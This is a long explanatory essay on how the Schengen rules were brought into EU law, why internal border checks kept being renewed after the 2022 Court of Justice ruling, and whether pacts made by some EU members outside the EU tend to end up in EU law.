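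In January 1998 the British official who chaired the working group told a House of Lords committee that the list would be ready in three or four weeks. In November Lord Wallace of Saltaire complained to the House that there was still no agreed text (Hansard, 1998). The committee had received a draft partly in English and partly in French, with long columns of reference numbers for reports that were not public. Three weeks before the treaty took effect, the newspaper *European Voice* reported that governments still disagreed widely about what the acquis contained (Coss, 1999). Justice ministers had just failed to settle the question and passed it to the foreign ministers.

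At its last meeting, on 28 April 1999, the Executive Committee adopted fifteen more decisions, on subjects including the payment of informers and its own dissolution. The Treaty of Amsterdam took effect three days later, on 1 May, and brought some 1,500 pages of Schengen rules and procedures into EU law.

The Council adopted the two decisions that sorted these rules on 20 May, at a meeting of research ministers. (Ministers of any kind can adopt a Council decision once their governments have agreed on it.)

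The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 1999/435/EC* (1999) lists everything in the acquis and then removes the items that did not need a place in the EU treaties. The Council allowed six reasons for leaving something out:

- it was not binding, and the Council could adopt something similar only through an instrument with no basis in the treaties;
- time or events had made it redundant;
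- it was about Schengen's own institutions, which EU procedures had replaced;
- EU legislation, or a legal act adopted by all the member states, already covered the subject;
- the coming agreement with Norway and Iceland made it unnecessary;
- it concerned something outside the EU's activities, such as money the Schengen states owed each other.

These filters removed 40 of the 99 Executive Committee decisions on the list, most of them on budgets, accounts and other financial matters. They also removed many of the Committee's declarations, including one on terrorism and one on drug tourism, because the declarations were not binding. From the Convention, the Council left out the asylum chapter, which the Dublin Convention had replaced, and most of the rules on firearms, which a 1991 EU directive now covered. It also left out the articles that set up the Executive Committee, and Article 142,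 the clause on replacing Schengen through new conventions. Leaving these provisions out did not repeal them, and the Council stated that they kept whatever legal validity they had.

### Two parts of the treaties, and a rule for deadlock

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 1999/436/EC* (1999) gave the remaining provisions a legal basis, which is the article of the EU treaties that gives the EU power to act on a subject. The legal basis also determines how the EU makes and changes the rules on that subject, and how far the Court of Justice can review them.

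The treaty moved borders, visas, immigration and asylum into the Community part of EU law but left policing and criminal justice in the intergovernmental part. The Schengen Convention covered all of these subjects, so the Council had to divide its provisions between the two parts one by one.

| | Community part | Intergovernmental part |
|---|---|---|
| Schengen subjects | Border checks, visas, travel by foreigners living legally in the area | Police cooperation, extradition and other criminal justice |
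| Who could propose new rules | Commission or a member state; after five years, only the Commission | Commission or a member state |
| Vote in the Council | Unanimity for at least five years, except on some visa matters | Unanimity, with minor exceptions |
| European Parliament | Gave opinions at first, with the prospect of an equal say later | Gave opinions |
| Court of Justice | Could interpret the rules, but only a country's highest courts could refer cases to it | Answered questions from national courts only if their country had accepted this |
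| Could individuals rely on the rules directly in court? | Yes, if a rule was clear enough | No |

In both parts, the protocol barred the Court from ruling on measures for "the maintenance of law and order and the safeguarding of internal security", so governments kept some of the most sensitive decisions outside its jurisdiction.

The Council could instead have adopted all the rules again as new EU laws. Schutte (2011), a senior Council lawyer writing in a personal capacity, notes in *UK v. EU* that assigning legal bases to existing rules allowed a faster and smoother transition. Adopting the rules again would have invited governments to reopen compromises that had taken ten years to reach. Assigning legal bases left the rules as they were, and a rule's legal basis mattered mainly when somebody wanted to change the rule or take a case to court.

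The thirteen Schengen states alone decided what the acquis contained, but all fifteen member states had to agree on the legal basis for each provision. Britain and Ireland could therefore veto the legal basis of rules that did not apply to them. The choice mattered to them because it affected the terms on which they could join later.

Sources disagree on how Britain used this power. Coss reported that Britain and Ireland wanted the entire acquis in the intergovernmental part. But Kate Hoey, the Home Office minister responsible, wrote to the Lords in April 1999 that Britain had always held that a provision's content should determine its place, and that the other governments had generally respected this. Her letter is in the Select Committee on European Communities' *Seventeenth Report* (1999). Much of the acquis went into the Community part, which fits Hoey's account better, though Britain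 may have taken a tougher position earlier in the talks.

If the fifteen could not agree on a provision's legal basis, the protocol placed it under the intergovernmental part of the treaties until the Council gave it one. This default prevented a gap on 1 May 1999, however slow the Council was. It covered the entire acquis for nearly three weeks, until the Council adopted its decisions on 20 May. The default also gave an advantage to any government that preferred the intergovernmental part, because that government only had to withhold its agreement. Coss reported that most observers expected Amsterdam to change Schengen little if the whole acquis ended up there.

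### The database that fitted neither part

The fallback rule had its most lasting effect on the SIS. The database held six kinds of alert. Five were mainly for police and courts: people wanted for extradition, missing people, people wanted as witnesses or for trial, people and vehicles to be watched, and stolen or missing objects. The sixth, a list of foreigners to be refused entry, was a matter of immigration law.

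According to the Select Committee on European Union, the Council could not agree on a legal basis for the SIS provisions because a single chapter of the Convention governed both immigration and police data. Immigration data belonged in the Community part and police data in the intergovernmental part. The Netherlands, supported by Belgium, declared that a number of the provisions should have a Community basis because they concerned the law on foreigners. Without agreement, the Council gave the SIS provisions no legal basis, and they fell into the intergovernmental part, in what Hoey called "an interim arrangement". The General Secretariat of the Council notes that the Council's decision simply marks them "for the record".

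The rather odd result was that a consulate could refuse someone a visa under Community law because of an entry in the SIS that was governed by rules outside Community law.

The fallback applied only to the rules inherited from Schengen. Any new measure needed the correct legal basis, even if the Council had never agreed on one for the rule it replaced. To create a successor database, SIS II, the Commission therefore had to propose three separate laws in May 2005: a regulation on immigration data, a second regulation giving vehicle registration authorities access to data on stolen vehicles, and a decision on police data.

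The three proposals show how much the legal basis mattered. The two regulations needed a qualified majority in the Council and the approval of Parliament, and both institutions adopted them on 20 December 2006. The decision on police data needed unanimity, and Parliament could only give an opinion. It was still pending in February 2007 because the Danish and Swedish parliaments had not finished examining it. Parliament also used its new power over the regulations. In early 2006 the Austrian government, then chairing the Council, tried to drop most of the Commission's proposed changes to the old Convention rules, but it had to give way on some because Parliament wanted to keep many of them and add its own.

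SIS II finally replaced the old database in April 2013. The interim arrangement had lasted almost fourteen years.

### From inherited text to EU regulations

For the first five years after Amsterdam, new border rules still needed the agreement of every participating government in the Council. The treaty allowed the Council to change this afterwards by a unanimous vote, which it did in December 2004. From January 2005, most measures on borders and irregular immigration could pass with a qualified majority in the Council and the approval of Parliament, a procedure known as co-decision.

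The biggest early product of the new procedure was the Schengen Borders Code, a regulation that Parliament and the Council adopted in March 2006. It replaced the Convention's articles on internal and external borders, along with the Executive Committee's manual for border guards. One article of the Code restated the Convention's central promise that people may cross internal borders without checks, and added "irrespective of their nationality", which the Convention had left implicit.

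The Code also kept states' right to bring back checks at their internal borders. The European Policy Centre's *Schengen governance package* calls this a "sovereignty clause" without which member states would not have taken part in Schengen. The Code turned the Convention's single paragraph on the subject into a procedure with conditions and time limits.

Replacing the Convention's text with a regulation made the rules easier to change. Before 1999, amending an article of the Convention required a new treaty that every signatory had to ratify. Parliament and the Council could amend the Code like any other EU law, and did so several times in the following decade. In March 2016 they merged the Code and its amendments into a new regulation without changing their substance. That regulation, since amended, is still in force. The Visa Code of 2009 replaced the Convention's chapter on short-stay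 visas and the Executive Committee's instructions to consulates.

Some of the Convention still applies in its 1990 wording, including the rule that nobody may be tried in one Schengen state for acts on which a court in another has given final judgment.

### Why the governments could do it

Thirteen of the fifteen governments that had to agree on amending the EU's treaties at Amsterdam had already signed the Schengen treaties, so they did not have to be persuaded of the rules' merits. They had to agree only on moving the rules into EU law and on what to offer the other two governments.

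Britain could have refused, as it had in the 1980s, but its veto would now have achieved much less. In 1985 the veto kept border checks in place throughout the Community. By 1997 seven countries had already opened their borders to each other under the Schengen Convention, and a British veto would only have kept their arrangement outside EU law. Britain also gained from the Treaty of Amsterdam, which removed the risk that the Court could one day find British passport checks unlawful under the Single European Act, which promised an area without internal frontiers.

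Britain and Ireland could opt out because the other members could still open their borders to one another. Travellers from either country went through an external border check. If the system had needed all fifteen members to work, exempting two would have defeated its purpose.

After the governments agreed on the treaty, all fifteen countries had to ratify it before it could change the law, so any one of them could have stopped it. Denmark and Ireland held referendums. Germany was the first to finish ratifying, in May 1998, and France was the last, on 30 March 1999, a month before the treaty took effect.

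## Did becoming law make the rules hold?

From May 1999, a government that broke the Schengen rules on border checks was breaking EU law and could be taken to court in two ways.

Under the infringement procedure, the Commission can sue a member state at the Court of Justice. If the state loses and still does not comply, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a financial penalty, though this takes several years. A person who thinks a border check was illegal can also contest it in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice to interpret EU law and must then apply the answer. Other countries' courts are expected to follow the same interpretation, and a state that clearly disregards it may have to pay damages.

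The Treaty of Amsterdam's limits on the Court, including the rule that only a country's highest courts could refer questions about borders, lasted until the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009. The courts therefore gave Schengen's central promise little protection during its first ten years as EU law.

Schengen countries also inspect each other. Experts from the Commission and other member states visit each country, sometimes unannounced, to see how it guards its external borders, issues visas and uses the shared databases. They then recommend improvements. This peer evaluation began before the Schengen rules became EU law, when the Schengen Executive Committee set up a standing evaluation committee in 1998. In 2026 the Council of the EU wrote that evaluations "continue to identify gaps that need to be urgently addressed". But they have done more to press countries with weak external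 borders than to remove checks at internal ones.

### Six months at a time

By 2015 the Schengen Borders Code had replaced the Convention's undefined "limited period" for checks at internal borders with fixed maximums. A state could check travellers for up to six months if it could foresee the threat, or two months if it had to act at once. The Council could also recommend checks for up to two years if a country's failure to control its external border put the whole area at risk.

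On 13 September 2015 Germany brought back checks at its border with Austria because of the number of people arriving to seek asylum. Eight other countries reintroduced checks that autumn. France did so in November, first for a UN climate conference and then because of the terrorist attacks in Paris.

Some of these countries soon stopped their checks. Germany, Austria, Denmark, Sweden and Norway used up the periods they could authorise themselves, and in May 2016 the Council recommended that they continue their internal border checks. It did so because an evaluation had found serious deficiencies in Greece's control of its external border, so peer evaluation helped to keep internal checks in place. The Council renewed its recommendation three times, until 11 November 2017. The five countries then went back to the six-month procedure and kept renewing their checks. France had relied on that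 procedure throughout.

The governments gave many reasons, including terrorism, people smuggling, rising asylum applications and weak external borders. *What Happens After the Court of Justice Has Given its Ruling?* (Salomon, 2025) collected their notifications to the Commission and concluded that Austria, Germany, Denmark and Sweden mainly wanted to prevent secondary migration, the onward movement of migrants from one Schengen country to another. France cited terrorism in almost every notification and, from October 2019, also cited secondary migration.

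Between 2006 and 2014, governments notified the Commission of restored border checks 36 times, according to a refugee organisation's deputy director quoted in Modern Ghana's *Increasing border checks across Europe test Schengen free movement*. The Commission's numbered list, *Member States’ notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026), reached 500 in August 2026. Each renewal gets its own number, so a single crisis can account for several entries.

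### A €36 fine at the Austrian border

Salomon, a legal scholar, is also the traveller whose case brought the six-month limit before the Court. In August 2019, while driving home from Croatia, he refused to show his travel documents at the Austrian border and told the officer that the checks broke EU law. The authorities fined him €36 for entering the country illegally. He appealed to a regional administrative court in Styria, where a single judge referred the question to the Court of Justice, a step the judge could not have taken before 2009.

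Several governments intervened to argue that checks could continue for as long as the threat did, and invoked their responsibility for national security under the EU treaties. On 26 April 2022, in joined cases C-368/20 and C-369/20, the Court rejected both arguments. It held that six months was the maximum for any one threat, and that the Code already took the states' security interests into account. A state could start another six months only if it faced a new threat, different in nature from the old one. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice sets limits on possibilities for Member States* noted that the new period could start as soon as the first ended. The Court also held that a state could not penalise somebody for refusing to show a passport at an unlawful check.

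The Styrian court ruled on 1 June that Austria had not shown any new threat since November 2017. Its checks had therefore been illegal for more than four years.

Austria dropped the fine and repaid most of Salomon's legal costs. But it had already extended its checks at the Slovenian and Hungarian borders by another six months on 11 May, two weeks after the Court's judgment. When members of parliament asked how this was compatible with the judgment, the interior ministry replied that there was "certainly a new threat". It described continuing migration, much as it had in earlier notifications. Austria extended the checks again in October, and they were still in place when Salomon was writing in July 2024.

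He could have sued again, but each Austrian regulation on border checks lasts six months, and a case in the administrative courts often takes longer. By the time a court annuls one regulation, the government has probably adopted the next.

The other governments also kept their border controls. Denmark's justice minister told parliament that the threat was new enough, but added that "we cannot deny that the European Court of Justice would see it differently." In France, three migrants' rights groups challenged the latest extension before the Council of State, the highest administrative court. It accepted that the threats were new, citing, among other things, an attack on a prison in northern Syria, although the Court of Justice had said that new elements in an existing threat were not enough.

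German courts were more critical but at first gave claimants no remedy. The Munich administrative court thought the German checks very likely broke EU law, but it dismissed a challenge because an identity check lasting a few minutes was too minor an interference for the claimant to sue over. In March 2025 the higher court in Munich ruled on the merits and found that a check in June 2022 had been unlawful. Leitner's *Effectively Protecting an Area without Internal Frontiers within the EU?* discusses the judgment as an example of individuals and national courts having to enforce the rules.

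Few people are in a position to do this. The checks are aimed mainly at people who are unlikely to go to court, such as migrants who entered irregularly and suspected criminals, as *Schengen Restored* (Cebulak and Morvillo, 2022) points out. Hauliers and commuters bear much of the burden, but Salomon found no case that either group had brought after the judgment.

### What the 2024 reform changed

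The governments did not obey the judgment, but it influenced the new law. The Commission's draft amendment to the Code, proposed in December 2021 before the judgment, could have allowed internal checks for an unlimited period. According to the Council of the EU (2022), the government then chairing the Council took the judgment into account and proposed allowing the longest extensions only in "major exceptional situations".

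The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1717* (2024) took effect in July 2024.

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen threat | Up to two months | One month, extendable to three |
| Foreseeable threat | Up to six months | Six months at a time, up to two years |
| Major exceptional situation | No further extension | Two more periods of six months, up to three years in total |
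| Migration within the Schengen area | Not a sufficient reason in itself | Sufficient if sudden, large-scale and likely to endanger the area as a whole |
| State's risk assessment | Part of the general duty to justify checks | Separate assessment required to extend checks beyond six months |
| Commission's opinion | Required if it had doubts | Also required once checks have lasted twelve months |

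The regulation also gives states alternatives to border checks. Police may carry out non-systematic checks near a border, and neighbouring countries that agree to cooperate may return migrants who are caught there and have no right to stay.

Salomon considers the reform a way of legalising a blatantly unlawful situation. That is fair about the time limits, since the maximum for a foreseeable threat is now at least four times as long. But the reform also addressed the argument Austria had used. A threat now counts as the same one if a state justifies its checks on the same grounds as before, so rewording the notification should not restart the time limit.

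In practice a government can still list so many grounds that some are bound to be new. The European Commission's summary of Slovenia's notification for the six months from December 2025 lists the Winter Olympics in Italy, terrorism, people and arms smuggling, hybrid threats from Russia and Belarus, and instability in places as far away as the Sahel and the African Great Lakes.

### Who still has checks, and has anyone been sued?

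In late November 2026, eight of the 29 Schengen countries had checks at internal borders that were due to end between March and June 2027. Fragomen's *European Union/Schengen Area* (2026), a law firm's alert for travellers, lists them as Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland and Sweden. They include all six countries that had kept renewing their checks since 2015.

Fewer countries check their internal borders now than in the spring, when the Commission listed ten. The Netherlands ended its checks in late September, according to 24 Канал's *В цих 7 країнах Шенгенської зони досі проводять перевірки на кордоні* (2026), and Slovenia is no longer on the list. France and Sweden check all their internal borders and Germany checks all its land borders, while Italy checks only its border with Slovenia and Norway only ports with ferry connections. Most travellers face occasional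 spot checks.

The reasons have changed as well. Denmark and Norway now cite the risk of Russian sabotage. Xinhua's *La Suède va rétablir ses contrôles aux frontières intérieures de l'espace Schengen* (2026) reported that Sweden began another six months of border controls on 12 November because it considers the security situation increasingly worrying given the war in Ukraine.

The Commission appears never to have taken any of these countries to court over the checks. Salomon found no infringement case up to 2024, and Leitner's later article describes the same inaction. Norway is outside the EU, so the infringement procedure does not apply to it. On 2 June 2026 the Commission issued opinions on nine countries. It accepted that their concerns were genuine but said that more efficient alternatives existed, and recommended that they work towards lifting the checks (European Commission, *Commission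 issues opinions on temporary internal border controls in Schengen Area*, 2026). Consultation was to follow. Germany refused within two days (Euronews, *Germany rejects EU request to scrap internal border controls*, 2026). In August it announced that it would extend its checks to at least mid-March 2027.

Salomon argues that the Commission held back because it needs governments' support for its legislation, including the reform of the Code. Commission officials told him they had been convinced that the checks were illegal after November 2017. They had drafted several critical opinions, but the commissioners' political advisers shelved them. One official called such an opinion "a shot across the bow of the member states", because a lawsuit would be the logical next step. Salomon interviewed only five people, all anonymously, and he was a party to the dispute. Still, his account fits research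 by Kelemen and Pavone, who found that the Commission has brought far fewer infringement cases of all kinds since 2004.

A dispute between Italy and Spain in the summer of 2026 suggests that little has changed. After a large number of migrants swam from Morocco to Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, Italy began checking passengers from Spain on 1 August. A week later Spain began checking passengers from Italy, and said publicly that it would stop when Italy did. Alemanno (2026) writes in *How Schengen Dies, and the Rule of Law With It* that nobody who entered Ceuta had reached mainland Spain, let alone Italy. On 1 October he and more than 100 other academics filed a complaint against the Commission, asking it to assess the checks and open infringement proceedings. They could not force it to, because the Court has long let the Commission decide whether to sue.

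By early November both countries had dropped the checks. If they had treated the events in Ceuta as an unforeseen threat, Italy's three-month limit would have run out at about that time. The limit may have helped end the dispute, or the two governments may have lost interest.

### Did the law fail, or did the exception save it?

The law does not seem to have succeeded in keeping border checks temporary. Six countries renewed their checks for years and continued after the Court told them what the limit was. The EU members among them then helped write a longer limit into the Code. The Commission could have sued these governments, but it also needed their votes. A regulator of AI companies could have different political reasons for not acting against a large one.

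On a more favourable reading, Schengen survived because governments could use the exception. A minister under pressure over asylum or terrorism could put police at the border without leaving Schengen, and no country has left. Twenty-one countries had no internal checks in November's count. Governments still notify the Commission and try to argue that each threat is new, which suggests the rule matters to them. New countries still want to join. On 1 December 2026 the Commission backed Cyprus's application, according to Euronews' *Brussels greenlights Cyprus bid to join Schengen* (2026).

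Some of this might have happened without EU law, because open borders are worth a lot of money. A 2016 study for the European Parliament, cited by its research service, EPRS, estimated that restoring checks at all Schengen land borders would cost €100 billion to €230 billion over ten years. The exception that allows temporary checks dates from the 1990 Convention. EU law added a fixed time limit and a court that could apply it, but governments found ways around both. EU law probably did more to keep countries in Schengen, since EU members cannot leave it on their own without leaving the EU.

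The new three-year maximum will be a harder test, because the Code does not let a state acting alone extend checks beyond it for the same threat. Germany has had checks at all its land borders since September 2024 (Tageblatt, *Dobrindt will Grenzkontrollen bis mindestens Mitte März*, 2026). If the three years began then, Germany will have to lift the checks by September 2027, show that it faces a new threat, or get the Council to recommend that they continue.

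## Do pacts made outside the EU usually end up in EU law?

Since Schengen, some EU member states have made other pacts without the rest, on subjects from workers' rights to patents. Five are similar enough to compare with Schengen.

At the Maastricht summit in December 1991, eleven of the twelve governments wanted the Community to make more law on working conditions and consulting employees, but Britain's Conservative government refused. The eleven put the new powers into a Social Policy Agreement, annexed to the Maastricht Treaty, and all twelve signed a protocol that let the eleven use the Community's institutions to make laws for themselves. After Labour won the British election in May 1997, it accepted the agreement, and the Treaty of Amsterdam moved the agreement's contents into the main text of the Community treaty.

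The Prüm Convention of 2005 began with Otto Schily, Germany's interior minister. He had failed to persuade the Council to create a European riot police force, or to let police search all available databases for people who fitted a terrorist profile. In March 2003 he turned to Schengen's founding states instead, according to Gaisbauer's comparison of the two pacts, *Costs and Benefits of Differentiated Integration* (2010). The convention that seven states eventually signed let their police search one another's records of DNA, fingerprints and vehicle registrations, but it included neither of Schily's earlier proposals. The negotiators called it "Schengen III" among themselves, but not in public, so as not to provoke the other governments and the Commission.

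In December 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis, Britain blocked a change to the EU treaties that would have tightened the rules on government budgets. In March 2012, 25 of the 27 member states signed a separate treaty whose main part, the Fiscal Compact, obliged them to write a balanced-budget rule into national law. In February 2012, the euro countries had also signed a treaty creating the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), a fund that lends to euro countries in financial trouble. In early 2013, 25 member states signed an agreement to set up the Unified Patent Court, which has heard patent disputes since June 2023.

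| Pact and year of signature | Signatories | Did the text foresee absorption? | In EU law by late 2026? | Years from signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schengen Agreement, 1985 | 5 of 10 member states | No, though the 1990 Convention provided for Community-wide conventions to replace its rules | Yes, nearly all of it, since 1999 | 14 |
| Social Policy Agreement, 1992 | 11 of 12 | No | Yes, since 1999 | 7 |
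| Prüm Convention, 2005 | 7 of 25 | Yes, a proposal within three years of entry into force | Mostly, since 2008 | 3 |
| Fiscal Compact, 2012 | 25 of 27 | Yes, within five years of entry into force | In substance since 2024, according to the Council | 12 |
| European Stability Mechanism, 2012 | 17 of 27, all in the euro area | No | No | 14 so far |
| Unified Patent Court Agreement, 2013 | 25 of 27 | No | No | 13 so far |

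The Fiscal Compact is the hardest to classify. The deadline for bringing it into EU law passed in January 2018, and the governments acted six years later by reforming the EU's budget rules. A recital in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive amending Directive 2011/85/EU on requirements for budgetary frameworks* (2024) states that the reform incorporates "the substance" of the Compact into EU law. That description is generous, because the main limits differ. According to the European Parliament's *The EU framework for fiscal policies*, the Compact limits a country's structural deficit, roughly its deficit after allowing for the state of the economy, to 0.5 per cent of GDP, or 1 per cent if its debt is low. Under the 2024 rules, the EU instead monitors the growth of government spending, and it asks countries that exceed its debt or deficit limits to aim for a deficit 1.5 points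 below the 3 per cent ceiling. The Compact also remains a separate treaty.

The two pacts stayed outside EU law for different reasons. In 2017 the Commission proposed turning the ESM into an EU body, but the governments kept it under their own treaty. The patent court's founders meant it to be an international court from the start, so it did not fail by staying outside EU law.

### Why the table gives no success rate

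By a generous count, four of the six pacts ended up in EU law. But the Social Policy Agreement was never really outside the EU, because it was annexed to an EU treaty and used the Community's institutions. Excluding it and counting the Fiscal Compact as still outside EU law leaves two out of five.

Several of the others were also only partly outside the EU. Governments can sue each other at the Court of Justice over the Fiscal Compact. They amended an EU treaty to confirm that the euro countries could set up the ESM. The Unified Patent Court rules on patents that exist under EU regulations. Only Schengen and Prüm began as ordinary treaties with no formal place in the EU's institutions.

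The bigger problem is that the list contains only well-known pacts. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig observe in *Differentiated Integration in the European Union* that research has concentrated on a few important cases, such as the single currency and Schengen. Gaisbauer mentions a failed German attempt in 2002 to repeat Schengen. It produced only regular meetings of five countries' interior ministers, so a list of treaties would omit it.

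The cases also influenced each other. Prüm's negotiators had studied Schengen and deliberately kept their agenda short, and five of their seven governments had founded Schengen, so treating the two as independent cases would overstate the evidence. For all these reasons, the list is no basis for estimating how likely the next pact is to become law. It does show that a pact can take three years or twelve to become EU law, and that this can happen without a clause providing for it.

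### How a few states can change what the others want

A government with a veto in the Council can't stop other governments from acting outside it. Gehring (1998), in *Die Politik des koordinierten Alleingangs* (roughly, "the politics of going it alone together"), uses this point to explain Schengen. As long as every government waited for the Council, Britain lost nothing by refusing. That changed once the Schengen states had started building a shared police database. Britain asked to take part in the database while staying out of the rest of Schengen, but was turned down because only members could use it.

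Gehring argues that such a strategy works only if the willing states can cooperate without their opponents and their cooperation gives outsiders a reason to join. Schengen easily met the first condition, since France and Germany could open their common border by themselves. EU members also need to have kept the power to act on the subject. They could not have made a separate pact on external trade, for example, because they had already given that power to the Community.

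The second condition can be put more exactly. An outsider joins when the gain from being inside, minus the cost of the rules, exceeds what it gets by staying out:

*gain inside − cost of the rules > gain outside*

When a country decides whether to join a pact, the only benefits that count are those that members can keep from outsiders, which economists call excludable. The country would receive any other benefits whether or not it joined.

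Suppose twelve countries can join a shared police database. Each member gains 2 points for every other member whose records it can search and loses 7 points by following the rules. Outsiders gain nothing. Four countries could not start this pact, because each would gain 6 points and lose 7. Five could, because each would gain 8. A sixth country would then gain 10 and lose 7, so it would join, and a seventh would gain 12.

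If the burden of the rules is twice as large for one country, at 14, that country will stay out while there are five members, because it would gain only 10 by joining. It will join once there are eight members, because it would then gain 16. A country with a burden of 30 will never join, because it would gain only 22 even if all eleven other countries were members.

Now suppose the same twelve countries can make a pact to cut air pollution. Each member loses 7 points by making its cuts, which give all twelve countries 2 points each, whether or not they have joined. With five members, each member gains 10 points and loses 7, for a net gain of 3. A country outside the pact also gains 10 but loses nothing. Joining would reduce its net gain to 5 (12 minus 7), so it stays out.

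An outsider would still have no reason to join if the pact had more members, because joining always adds 2 to its total and subtracts 7. The pact may even lose members, since any of the five could leave and have 8 instead of 3. Yet if all twelve took part, each would have 17, compared with nothing if there were no pact.

The five could still attract the outsider by offering members something else, worth more than 5 points, that outsiders could not have. The euro countries did this with the Fiscal Compact. A government that keeps its debts under control helps its neighbours whether or not they have signed anything. But the ESM lends only to countries that have signed the Compact, as the European Parliament notes, so a government that might one day need a rescue had a reason of its own to sign. (Whether the benefits of AI safety can be made excludable in a similar way matters a good deal for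 developers' pacts.)

### Which subjects draw outsiders in

*Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union* (Kölliker, 2001) turned this reasoning into a theory of differentiated integration, in which some EU members integrate further than others. The theory ranks six types of policy by how strongly cooperation among a few states attracts the rest. Under this theory, reluctant states are most likely to join eventually when members can keep outsiders from the benefits and those benefits grow with each new member, as in the database example.

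They are least likely to join where the problem concerns a common-pool resource, which anyone can use but which shrinks for others as each user gains. Kölliker's example is tax. If a group of countries agrees on a minimum tax on companies, a country outside can keep its own rate low and attract the group's investors. Unlike the outsider in the pollution example, which only gets a free ride, this country gains at the members' expense, and it may gain more as the group grows.

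Kölliker tested the theory on four policies. The single currency, Schengen and the Dublin Convention on asylum had benefits that could be withheld from outsiders and that grew as more countries joined, and all three succeeded. Tax harmonisation, the common-pool case, had proved extraordinarily difficult. Four cases are a small sample, but a later one also fits the theory. In January 2013 eleven countries obtained permission to introduce a common tax on financial transactions under the EU's procedure for smaller groups of member states. They never agreed on the details, and the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2026. The Council's lawyers had also doubted that the tax was legal, so the theory may not fully explain its failure.

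Gehring and Kölliker disagree about what made Schengen attractive. Gehring doubts that the Schengen states expected their benefits to grow disproportionately with every new member, and thinks it was enough that outsiders could not share those benefits. Gaisbauer sides with Kölliker, because both Schengen and Prüm had a database at their core. A police database becomes more useful as more countries add records to it, so members have good reason to want the remaining EU states to join. In 2007 Wolfgang Schäuble, Schily's successor, recommended extending Prüm to all 27 member states because it would give the EU an "enormous body of data".

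These theories explain the countries that joined Schengen better than the two that didn't. Britain never opened its borders to the Schengen states before it left the EU in 2020, and Ireland still checks travellers from them. Gaisbauer's explanation is that the two had little to gain, because they already shared a common travel area and most travellers from the continent would have had to stop at a port or airport anyway. In the numerical example, they resemble the country that would lose more by joining than the pact could offer it.

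Political scientists who study the EU as a whole give more weight to domestic politics. Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023) cite a theory, developed by Frank Schimmelfennig, Dirk Leuffen and Berthold Rittberger, that two forces shape integration. Interdependence, the degree to which countries affect one another, makes governments want common rules. Politicisation, which happens when voters and parties start to fight about European integration, makes such rules harder to accept. Where these forces differ between countries, some will integrate and others will stay out, possibly for good. On border checks, Britain depended less on its neighbours than Belgium did, and British politicians argued more about sovereignty.

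The Social Policy Agreement also fits this theory better than Kölliker's. An outsider with looser employment law can undercut its neighbours, as a country with low taxes can, so Britain had a reason to stay out. It joined because an election brought in a government that wanted these rules, and the same government insisted on keeping border checks. The joining condition still holds, but only if "gain" and "cost" mean gain and cost as the government of the day sees them, which an election can suddenly change.

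*Ever looser union* (2011) argues that differences in what governments want are not enough to explain pacts like Schengen, because they could just as well lead to no integration. The other states also have to allow integration among only some members. They are more willing to do so when a large group wants to go ahead, the EU has not yet done much in that area, and outsiders and insiders do each other little harm. Schengen met all three conditions by 1997.

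### Was Schengen really a laboratory?

Jörg Monar, a scholar of European police and justice cooperation, gives another explanation in *The Dynamics of Justice and Home Affairs* (2001). He argues that policing, borders and asylum became a major field of EU policy within a decade partly because governments had "laboratories" in which to develop cooperation before the EU took it over. These were Schengen, the Council of Europe (a larger organisation separate from the EU) and Trevi, an informal forum in which the Community's interior ministers had discussed terrorism and crime since the 1970s. He also points to forces that pushed governments to use what they had developed, such as new cross-border threats and the wish to hand certain national problems to the EU.

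Schengen was clearly a "laboratory" in the sense that officials learned to work together there and drafted rules that the EU could later adopt. There is much weaker evidence that governments used it to test rules and would have dropped any that failed.

Gaisbauer argues that the word "laboratory" was mainly a justification. The five governments needed a respectable reason for excluding their partners, and calling Schengen a laboratory implied that it would benefit everyone. In Gaisbauer's view, both Schengen and Prüm made decisions easier and exclusion more acceptable, but did not establish that the policies worked well. The timing supports this, since the reform talks that led to the Treaty of Amsterdam began just three months after the first Schengen borders opened.

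The Prüm Convention had an even shorter trial. In January 2007, Germany asked the other governments to adopt the convention's contents after exchanging DNA data with Austria for less than two months. It could show that German police had found 1,510 matches between DNA from unsolved cases and Austrian records, 41 of them in homicide cases. The House of Lords Select Committee on European Union pointed out in its *Eighteenth Report* that the first comparison of two databases clears a backlog built up over years, so later months would bring far fewer matches. It called Germany's suggestion that the number would keep rising "highly misleading".

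Scholars also disagree about whether Schengen was a strategy at all. Gehring thinks its founders intended from the start to get the blocked Community talks moving. Gaisbauer sees a good deal of improvisation, and cites research suggesting that Chancellor Kohl announced the Saarbrücken Agreement without telling his own interior ministry. This matters to anyone who wants to copy Schengen, because a lucky improvisation is harder to repeat than a plan. Prüm is better evidence that governments can deliberately turn a pact made outside the EU into EU law.

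### The objection to finished rules

Critics of outside pacts have two main complaints. The first is that such pacts split the common legal order. Countries that join later under a unanimity rule can demand exceptions, and some parts of the pact never become EU law. Gaisbauer concludes that such pacts always cause this fragmentation, and that larger pacts cause more of it. Monar likewise lists fragmentation among the drawbacks of the rapid growth of EU policy on justice and policing, along with weak control by parliaments and courts.

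The second complaint is that a small group writes rules that everyone else has to accept. The Prüm Convention is the usual example. Its negotiators attracted so little attention that the president of the European Parliament admitted, five months after the signing, that he had never heard of it. At a meeting in Dresden in January 2007, Germany asked the other ministers whether they supported putting the contents of the convention into EU law "1-to-1". Four days later the Council's officials had a draft that copied most of it word for word. The draft had no estimate of its costs or effects, both of which the Commission would have provided. Germany gave the European Parliament barely more than the legal minimum of three months to comment, and left the Council two working days to read Parliament's response.

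The governments outside the Prüm pact hardly resisted its move into EU law. The Select Committee on European Union found it remarkable how little they seemed to have questioned the text. Britain got one provision removed, which would have let police cross a border without permission in an emergency. Several governments worried about the cost of building compatible databases and were promised EU money. The Register (2007) reported that another British parliamentary committee complained that Prüm had entered the EU framework "almost as a fait accompli".

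Some critics thought the procedure illegitimate. Elspeth Guild, a professor of migration law, told the Lords that moving privately negotiated treaties into EU law "appears underhanded and dishonest". The Select Committee on European Union concluded that the seven states had certainly broken the spirit, and perhaps the letter, of their duty to cooperate loyally with the Community.

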